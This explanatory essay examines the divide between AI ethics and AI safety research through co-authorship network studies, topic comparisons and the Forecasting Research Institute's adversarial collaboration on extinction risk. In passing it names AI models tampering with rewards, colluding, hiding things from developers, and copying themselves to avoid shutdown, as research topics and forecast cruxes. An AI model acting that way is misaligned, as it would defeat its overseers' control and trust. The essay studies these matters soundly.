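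There is little sign that a common opponent has brought AI ethics and EA closer together. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, published a position paper in September 2025, eight months into Trump's second term. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but sees weaknesses in both EA and longtermism. It also argues that both get outsized resources because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions and the political activity allied with those ambitions, especially that of the current US administration. Two months later, Sacks was attacking EA as an enemy of that administration's AI policy. The paper shows that criticism of EA continued after Trump returned to office, but it was published too early to show any response to the attacks of 2026.

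In more recent interviews, from November and December 2026, Gebru's main target is now AI companies and governments rather than EA. Her criticism has not become milder, though, and she is only one critic.

Research on political crises gives reason to doubt that attacks from the right will calm social media. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) examined posts by Republican and Democratic accounts around the attempted assassination of Trump and the end of Joe Biden's campaign in July 2024. Posts hostile to the other party usually drew the most engagement, but after a threat to a party's own leader, posts expressing solidarity within the party drew more engagement than before. Hostile posts may also have drawn more engagement when the threat was to the other party. If AI researchers behave similarly, effective altruists under attack would share more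 posts defending EA, while its longstanding critics would engage more with posts against it.

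## How far apart the two research communities are, measured from their papers

Research papers are a better guide to what most people in AI safety and AI ethics do than social media, which shows how a few of them argue. To measure the distance between the fields, Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers together, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the papers are about. Both teams found a real separation, though some of the most striking figures look ordinary when compared with what would be expected by chance.

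### Sorting papers by keyword

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "copyright". If a paper contained at least one keyword, they used a language model to check whether its main topic was really AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

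The keywords also determined each paper's label. Roytburg and Miller divided the number of safety keywords in a paper by the number of all keywords found in it, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. A score of 1 meant pure safety (2,874 papers), 0 meant pure ethics (2,959), and anything in between meant mixed (609). They labeled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers together. For the network of authors, they dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people, about a fifth of the total.

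Keywords are a crude way to sort papers into safety and ethics. In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the keyword lists caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model was good at removing irrelevant papers, with two human annotators agreeing with it on 109 and 113 of 120 decisions. But it didn't change the keyword scores, so a safety paper that mentions copyright once still counts as mixed.

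### Who writes with whom

A toy network of six researchers shows how the measures work:

- Ann, Ben and Carla work on safety, and each has written a paper with the other two.
- Dev, Eva and Finn work on ethics. Eva has written with Dev and with Finn.
- Carla and Dev have written a paper together.

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Here, five of the six links do, or 83%. Homophily can also be calculated for each group. Three of the four links that involve a safety researcher stay within safety (75%), and two of the three that involve an ethics researcher stay within ethics (67%).

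The real network has almost the same proportions. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, only about half of the links would stay within a group, so the two communities are clearly separated.

However, Roytburg and Miller go too far in describing these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. By their definition, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because its keywords would count towards both authors' scores and make at least one of them mixed. The links between the fields must therefore involve people with mixed records whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side without explaining how.

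Of the 4,564 authors, 51% count as mixed. Someone with ten papers on jailbreaking and one on hate speech would count as mixed, so the figure doesn't show that half of these researchers belong to both communities. But it fits Bristow and colleagues' argument that two opposed camps are a poor model of the field.

### How many steps apart

Homophily covers only direct co-authors. Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between people who have never written together. In the toy network, Ann is two steps from Dev because Carla has written with both. Of the nine possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, four are within two steps of each other.

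To see what chance would produce, the researchers kept all the links in place and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the people. In the toy network, shuffling puts an average of six of the nine mixed pairs within two steps of each other. The actual number is four, so the two groups are further apart than the shape of the network alone would make them.

In the real network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, versus 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The table compares safety–ethics pairs with pairs from the same field.

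| Steps | Safety–safety pairs connected | Ethics–ethics pairs connected | Safety–ethics pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another given ethics researcher. Much of the difference between the columns exists because safety authors are closely connected to each other. At seven steps, the gap between safety–ethics pairs and the average for within-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

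The 21.5% benchmark may also be too high, since it exceeds the five-step average for pairs within a field (19.3%). This is probably because the shuffling gave some labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more co-authors. So the path measures show a gap, but a much smaller one than the 83.1% suggests.

### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller's most quotable finding is that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. The 5% of authors with the most connections, about 230 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. (The abstract attributes this to 5% of papers, but the analysis ranked authors.)

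The toy network shows why such a figure can mislead. Carla is on all nine shortest paths between the groups, but with shuffled labels she would still be on 73% of the paths on average, because she has the most co-authors. In the real network, the top 5% of authors are on 86.4% of the paths after the labels are shuffled, only 1.7 percentage points less than before. The top 1% are on 58.0% of the real paths and 52.9% of the shuffled ones. So most of the concentration is unrelated to the split between safety and ethics.

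In *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post about 200 safety papers, a group of social science PhD students report that within AI safety too, a small number of researchers with several affiliations hold the network together.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the fields extremely fragile, because removing the best-connected authors breaks so many paths. After they removed 200 people, the share of paths that ran through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. It fell by about as much with shuffled labels, from 86.4% to 47.5%. Losing a few prolific people would therefore hurt contact between almost any two groups in this network, including these two fields.

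### What counts as a safety paper

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) matched 4,317 of these papers to a separate collection and relabeled them with a language model. The new labels agreed with 81.1% of the old ethics labels but only 27.3% of the old safety labels. The model classified most of the other safety papers as reliability (31.0%) or general machine learning (32.1%).

The difference comes mainly from how each study defines AI safety. Silva counts research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, while Roytburg and Miller also include robustness and most work on explaining models. Their definition would cover a paper on image classifiers that fail on blurry photographs, which Silva's would treat as reliability research. Many of Roytburg and Miller's safety authors may therefore have no connection to the community that grew up around LessWrong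 and EA grants, and part of the distance they measured is between AI ethics and ordinary engineering.

Silva also examined where the two fields publish, using 69,290 papers from ten conferences. General conferences on machine learning or language published 97.1% of the safety papers and about two-thirds of the ethics papers. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences.

Silva's main purpose is to criticise AI safety for neglecting racism against Black people, and none of the 2,182 safety abstracts in the sample names a Black community. Harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 11% of the safety abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. This gap is partly a result of how harm was counted. A mention of catastrophic risk alone didn't count as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could be recorded as not mentioning harm.

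### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned each paper to a field according to where they found it, which avoided the problem of defining safety by keyword. The latest version of their study covers 3,555 papers, about half from FAccT and AIES and half from safety organisations, individual researchers and an earlier review of safety research. It excludes blog posts.

The two researchers listed 60 kinds of risk for ethics and 56 for safety, and revised the lists together over three rounds. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three risks. That researcher did this twice, once using only the list for the paper's own field and once using both lists. If an ethics paper fitted a category from the safety list, or the reverse, that pointed to a shared concern. Nobody else repeated the coding, so it depends on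 one reader's judgment.

Bias in automated decisions dominated the ethics papers, with 843 of them assigned to it. Some risks appeared almost only in ethics research:

- environmental damage that falls unequally on different places
- software that manages and monitors workers
- people having no way to challenge an automated decision
- companies collecting data without consent

Others appeared almost only in safety research:

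- agents that tamper with their own reward signals
- systems that improve themselves repeatedly
- several AI systems colluding
- a model's written reasoning not matching how it reached its answer

The team also found seven concerns that the fields share, though each field approaches them differently.

| Shared concern | Emphasis in AI ethics | Emphasis in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models nobody can interpret | Explanations that affected people can use | Understanding, monitoring and controlling the model |
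| Misspecified systems | Misunderstandings between people and machines, and bias that emerges in use | Not knowing how a system works or should work |
| Poor benchmarks and reproducibility | Fair outcomes | Weak performance, misuse and uncontrolled capabilities |
| Inadequate governance | Liability and accountability | Reliability throughout a system's life |
| Opaque data | Where data came from, and illegal or copyrighted content | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
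| Data that changes over time | Systems that become unfair | Systems that perform worse |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands, and more recently jailbreaking | Jailbreaking and data poisoning |

Papers from the two communities can share a heading but address different problems. Someone refused a loan because of a model's output wants to know what to change before applying again. A safety researcher studying the same model may want to know whether it is hiding something from its developers, and a method for detecting that may not help the applicant. Benchmarks seem a better area for cooperation, since researchers in both fields complain that many tests don't measure what they are supposed to, and a more valid test would help both.

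### Are the fields converging?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the texts were. They used a program to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for how much the paper discusses fairness and one for how much it discusses control. An ethics paper with the values 3 and 1 and a safety paper with the values 1 and 3 would have a similarity of 0.6. A later safety paper with the values 2 and 3 would have a similarity of 0.79 to the same ethics paper.

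The average similarity between the two collections rose over the years as safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper, not the reverse. This might mean that safety researchers are taking up more of the subjects that ethics researchers study.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may explain part of the recent rise, because they make scientific prose more uniform. These tools presumably affect both fields, so they explain a general convergence better than a one-sided one. The rise may also have occurred because both fields now study chatbots and so use many of the same words. Both explanations could hold even if safety researchers had read nothing from AI ethics.

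### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four modes of engagement. In radical confrontation, people mainly try to discredit the other field. In disengagement, they avoid the tensions between the fields. In compartmentalized coexistence, they acknowledge each other but keep separate agendas, for example at a conference with one track for fairness and another for alignment. In critical bridging, they set out where they disagree and look for specific problems to work on together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging, but they accept that confrontation can be useful when it exposes hidden assumptions or shows whose evidence counts.

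To find out how common each mode is, they had a language model score every paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field's positions and on how far it brings both fields' concerns together. A human check of 272 papers agreed reasonably well with the scores.

| Mode | Direct engagement | Joint treatment of concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
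| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't show whether a lack of engagement was deliberate. Someone who writes about a new fairness metric usually has no reason to discuss rogue AI, and most papers in any field don't discuss neighboring fields. Without a comparison, such as how often computer vision papers discuss robotics, it is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusually high.

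Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from AI ethics, while 38 of the 59 bridging papers came from AI safety. This matches the impression on the EA Forum that ethics researchers criticise safety researchers more than the reverse. But those 26 papers are under 2% of the ethics collection. The label also doesn't measure tone, so a courteous paper that discusses longtermism at length and rejects it could score high on engagement and low on joint treatment, and count as radical confrontation.

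Even the papers that engage with the other field seldom deny the risks its researchers worry about. A language model recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies in the papers from the three rarer modes. About 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified, and only 1.4% contested the risk or remedy. Nobody checked this coding independently, but it suggests that the published disagreement is more about conditions and priorities than about whether the other field's problems exist.

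Neither bibliometric study recorded who belongs to EA, how far researchers trust the other field, or how hostile they feel towards it. Two researchers may never write together because they dislike each other, or because one studies hiring software and the other studies robots. The two teams also didn't follow researchers before and after a panel or workshop, so their studies can't show whether such a meeting changed anything. That would require comparing the later work of attendees with that of similar people who didn't attend.

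Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. They recruited most of them through IASEAI, a professional body for both communities, so the sample probably leans towards people who are open to the other field. Technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines than other researchers did, and placed less value on studies with human participants. The main obstacles to such studies were practical, including a lack of time, money and access to participants. A safety researcher trained to run benchmarks may therefore avoid the interviews and fieldwork common in AI ethics without objecting to the people who do them.

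## The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tested whether meeting the other side changes anyone's mind, which neither bibliometric study could show. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI might destroy humanity, had them argue for eight weeks, and recorded their forecasts before and after. By the end they could explain each other's arguments well but had hardly changed their estimates. Most of the skeptics were expert forecasters, so the project is better evidence about AI safety's dispute with forecasters than about its dispute with AI ethics.

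### The method and its record

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree first have to describe each other's position fairly, often under a neutral arbiter. Before anyone collects data, they agree on what each possible result would mean and commit to publishing the result, whatever it is. In an ordinary academic dispute, by contrast, each side runs its own experiments and the other side criticizes them afterwards.

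The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez worked in roughly this way in the 1980s, when they designed four experiments together to find out why their goal-setting studies had conflicted. Kahneman independently developed a similar procedure about ten years later, which he hoped would bring research closer to the ideal of science as a shared, cumulative product.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which provides the fullest evidence on how such projects turn out. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results had favoured the opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. Still, most rated the work better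 than their other research, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again.

These scholars are probably more positive than most people who try the method, because all of them had finished or nearly finished a project. Tetlock is also an advocate of adversarial collaboration. Scott Alexander ran contests on his old blog, Slate Star Codex, in which people who disagreed wrote an essay together. According to a comment on *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, an EA Forum post, many teams in the 2019 contest dropped out. This account is second-hand, but a survey of finished projects would miss failures of this kind.

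Completed adversarial collaborations often end with a more complicated question than they started with. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes et al., 2025) tested whether conservatives are less willing than others to change their beliefs in response to evidence, whether people at both political extremes are, or whether ideology makes no difference. It reported two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants. An earlier version of the title summarized the result as "The Answer Depends on the Question".

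The best-known recent adversarial collaboration is the Cogitate consortium's test of two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and it is located mainly towards the back of the brain's cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central part. Supporters of both theories helped to set the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published these in advance in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

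*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reported results from brain recordings of 256 people as they looked at images for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but they did not. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Other predictions of both theories did better.

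*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that the consortium declared no winner and that supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. The dispute in the field also continued. In September 2023, after the consortium had announced its first results, more than a hundred researchers signed a public letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The participants were able to work together on a test they had agreed on, but researchers outside the project were not bound by that agreement.

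The method also has a subtler weakness, which *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes in a similar project on consciousness. Looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises, and the resulting tests may concern a side issue for some of the theories. FRI had a version of this problem because its participants disagreed about the year 2100 but needed questions that could be settled by 2030.

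### The tournament that came before

FRI's project followed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) estimated the risk from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, explained the tournament's purpose in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said people who debate policy on these risks implicitly assume the risks are large enough to matter, but hardly ever state the probability they start from.

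The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because nobody could soon prove a forecast about 2100 wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

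Some readers and participants had a simpler explanation, which was that the discussion had been too shallow, some of the experts knew little about machine learning, and the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. FRI designed the 2023 project partly to find out whether they were right.

### Who took part, and what they did

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of eleven people. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and had stood out for good reasoning and a collaborative manner. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and FRI expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded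 the project, recommended some of them, and others came through the wider EA community.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years.

Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators from FRI led about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum threads became combative. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

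The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. FRI asked the skeptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. It also arranged three sessions where the skeptics could question experts on AI risk. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for AI risk persuades skeptics than of whether skeptics can reassure concerned participants.

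### What happened to the forecasts

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even at the end, the most worried skeptic gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group.

The skeptics' arguments probably explain little of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk that spring, shortly after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public opinion that had culminated in "a public statement by most of the leading figures", probably the extinction statement of 30 May. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and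 one corrected a typing error.

The skeptics' low figure is also weak evidence that the risk is low, since FRI chose them for already believing that. In a passage discussed on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, the writer had lowered their own estimate the last time superforecasters reached this result, but refused to keep lowering it. That seems right, because asking many of the same people again doesn't provide a second independent opinion.

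Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- the groups had not engaged enough, or did not understand each other
- they expected different developments by 2030
- they expected different developments in the longer run
- they had different worldviews, and AI was only one subject on which these led to different conclusions

The researchers found little support for the idea that the groups misunderstood each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other's case closely resembled what the other group had written. For instance, both groups listed the skeptics' view that killing every human is very hard and the concerned group's view that nobody knows how to align a very capable system. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the other group. Of the eleven concerned participants, six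 were satisfied and three were dissatisfied.

People can summarize an argument without appreciating its strength. But the result makes it hard to argue that the skeptics were unworried only because nobody had explained the problem to them.

### What would change their minds by 2030

The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can, outside the laboratory, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely, and the median skeptic 1%. If it happened, the median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it did not, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. This was the best crux for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs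 of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4% or more until 2030, if AI became a partisan issue, or if the US government required companies to test models before release.

Each group would learn most from its own experts changing their minds. For skeptics, that meant superforecasters becoming more worried, and for the concerned group, well-known alignment researchers becoming less worried. The median skeptic's forecast would not change if those alignment researchers became less worried. One skeptic explained that these researchers thought very differently, so if they could not convince the skeptic now, it need not matter if they later changed their minds.

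Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating such a change as a sign of important new evidence, rather than simply following their friends. Either explanation makes persuasion harder, because each group would look to people it already trusts, and those people mostly share its views.

The conditional forecasts were shaky. FRI asked participants twice how likely an existential catastrophe would be if, by 2030, AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The median concerned participant's answer fell from 37% in ten-minute forecasts to 17% after about an hour's thought, moving from above the group's starting estimate to below it. Perhaps they had come to think that such disasters would frighten governments into acting. Since more time can reverse the direction of an answer, small differences between cruxes don't mean much.

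### How a crux can narrow a disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the METR question would reduce the disagreement by about 5% on average.

They illustrate a good crux with two imaginary people. A concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks the crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. A skeptic starts at 1%, also gives the crux a 20% chance, and moves to 3.37% or 0.41%. The possible new estimates average out to the old ones:

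- concerned: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%
- skeptic: 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%

They have to. If people expected an answer to make them more worried on average, they should be more worried already.

Rosenberg and colleagues present these as separate examples, but suppose that both people have the same crux in mind.

| Outcome | Probability | Concerned | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
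| Not yet known | – | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| The crux happens | 20% | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.83 points |
| It doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.29 points |

If the crux happens, the two people almost agree, with a gap of 2.83 percentage points, but if it doesn't, the gap is 29.29 points. Both give the crux a 20% chance, so the average gap afterwards is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, which is still 24 points. The average gap never shrinks when two people give a crux the same probability, because each person's estimate averages out to where it started, and so does the difference between them. The average gap grows if the crux might reverse which estimate is higher. A crux can therefore be expected to narrow the gap in percentage points only if the two people disagree about how likely it is.

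The 5% figure comes from two real participants who disagreed about this, a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael. Blake gave the METR question a 15% chance of a "yes" and Yael gave it 31.5%.

| METR question | Blake | Yael | Gap | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 1.135 |
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 1.603 |
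| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 0.923 |

FRI first combined Blake's and Yael's probabilities of a "yes" by taking the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product). Blake's 15% is odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's 31.5% is odds of 0.460. The geometric mean is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%.

FRI then measured disagreement with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much accuracy one person would lose by keeping their own forecast if the other person's were right. The losses for both people add up to the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between the natural logarithms of their odds. Before anyone knows the answer, this total is 0.227 × 5.00, or 1.135. Its expected value afterwards is 0.2217 × 1.603 + 0.7783 × 0.923, or 1.074. That is about 5.3% lower, which matches FRI's 5.35% apart from rounding.

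FRI also reports the result as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48, which is 22.7 reduced by 5.35%. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7.

The narrowing depends heavily on the combined probability. With Yael's own 31.5%, the average gap would stay at 22.7 points, so Yael would have no reason to expect the two to agree more in 2031. With Blake's 15%, it would fall to about 20.9. A "yes" would worry both of them more and widen the gap, so the expected narrowing comes entirely from the chance of a "no", which would reassure Yael and bring Yael's estimate closer to Blake's.

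A crux can also widen a disagreement. A concerned participant called Riley would go from 30% to 15% if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, and up to about 34% if they did not. A skeptic called Claire would stay at one in a billion either way, and thought the researchers were very unlikely to change their minds. By FRI's measure, the disagreement between Riley and Claire would grow by about 10% on average.

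### Closer agreement over a thousand years

Although their headline forecasts differed, both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking (90% for the median skeptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected robotics and the adoption of new technology to lag far behind AI's cognitive abilities, and some important tasks to still need people.

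At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

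Much of the agreement comes from the wider definition. The concerned group's final median forecast was more than 160 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times theirs for the wider set of outcomes in the same period. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in a comment on FRI's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024). He thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading.

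The agreement over 1,000 years is less useful than it looks. Nobody can check such a forecast, and many participants stressed how speculative their long-range forecasts were. The agreement also obscures the difference in timing, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do now. There is time to learn from less capable systems if the danger lies mostly after 2100, but there may not be if it is most likely before 2050.

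### Different starting points

The groups also reasoned differently about the future. Skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought AI was too unusual for past rates of change to be a good guide. They pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often led to the extinction of other species, such as large mammals on most continents.

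According to Teshi, a concerned participant, skeptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the things that must all go right for it to survive. If each list had five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the skeptics' method would give a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned group's would give 97%. The underlying disagreement is over which list describes the world, and no forecast about 2030 settles it.

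### How the forecasts look in 2026

Most of the crux questions run until 2030, so it is too early to score the two groups on them, but the 2022 tournament offers some earlier evidence. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that then happened. They had also expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts had expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

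This counts against the skeptics' general view that technology takes longer than people expect. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the 2023 participants had mostly said that such progress wouldn't change their estimates. One of the quick questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median skeptic thought this 20% likely, and the median concerned participant 10%. AI has since solved famous open problems, but the median skeptic had said a "yes" would leave their estimate of existential catastrophe at about 0.1%, and the median concerned participant had expected to end up at 20%. By FRI's measure, a "yes" would push the groups slightly further apart.

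The METR question could matter more, though people may well disagree about the answer. An AI system might count as copying itself whether it starts new copies on ordinary servers or breaks into secured computing clusters, which is much harder.

FRI wanted to know whether smaller groups, more time or meetings in person would work better. Nobody seems to have repeated the project with AI ethics researchers, although the rival *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams have since written a joint essay.

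### Where AI ethics researchers fit in

FRI's account of its recruitment does not mention AI ethics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, who are generalists. The two domain experts came from the tournament's pool of specialists, which included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and existential risk researchers at think tanks. The participants are anonymous, so one of the two may have worked on fairness or accountability, but FRI did not choose anyone to represent that field.

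An AI ethics researcher might give the same 0.12% estimate as the median skeptic for different reasons. The skeptics expected AI to surpass people at most kinds of thinking this century, whereas Gebru dismisses the idea of godlike machines. Many of the skeptics also considered themselves worried about AI, and one told the other group that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They had also agreed to spend weeks studying the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Someone who considers that argument a distraction might refuse to do so on principle.

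The project also left out most of what AI ethics researchers study. Matthews (2024), writing in Vox, distinguished its scenarios from problems that AI already causes, such as racial and gender bias. FRI came closest with a question about whether people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100. The median skeptic thought this 4% likely and the median concerned participant 2%. So people who doubt that AI will kill everyone may still worry about other harms at least as much as AI safety researchers do.

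The results suggest that a one-hour panel between the two fields is unlikely to change many estimates of extinction risk, since paid and courteous participants barely moved each other in eight weeks. A panel might still correct caricatures, because these participants learned to describe views they rejected. It is harder to say whether it would reduce hostility. FRI chose people partly for their collaborative manner and did not measure trust before and after, so its project shows little about people who already dislike each other.

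Changing those estimates may also matter less than FRI's design implies. One skeptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. On that view, people can disagree widely about the odds and still support the same laws.

An adversarial collaboration with AI ethics researchers would need a different arrangement. Open Philanthropy paid for FRI's project, suggested participants and helped choose the skeptics' reading. Under FRI's rules, a panel of its own researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The skeptics accepted this, but Gebru objects to that kind of influence over research. Her side would probably want another funder and an arbiter whom both groups trusted.

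The distraction claim would make a better subject than extinction, because much of the evidence on grants, hearings and laws already exists. The two sides could agree in advance on what result would change their minds, but they would have to avoid choosing measures just because they are easy to count. Counting the witnesses from each field at a hearing, for example, may be a poor way to judge whose advice the legislators followed.

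## Papers written jointly by people who disagree

A joint paper is easier to arrange than an adversarial collaboration, because the authors only need to write something they will all sign. The best-known recent example came from two teams that had published rival accounts of the future in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a story in which AI progress accelerates and, within a few years, humanity dies out. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

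### How two rival teams wrote one essay

The teams had argued in public before they wrote together. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* side, lists three debates between members of the two teams and argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

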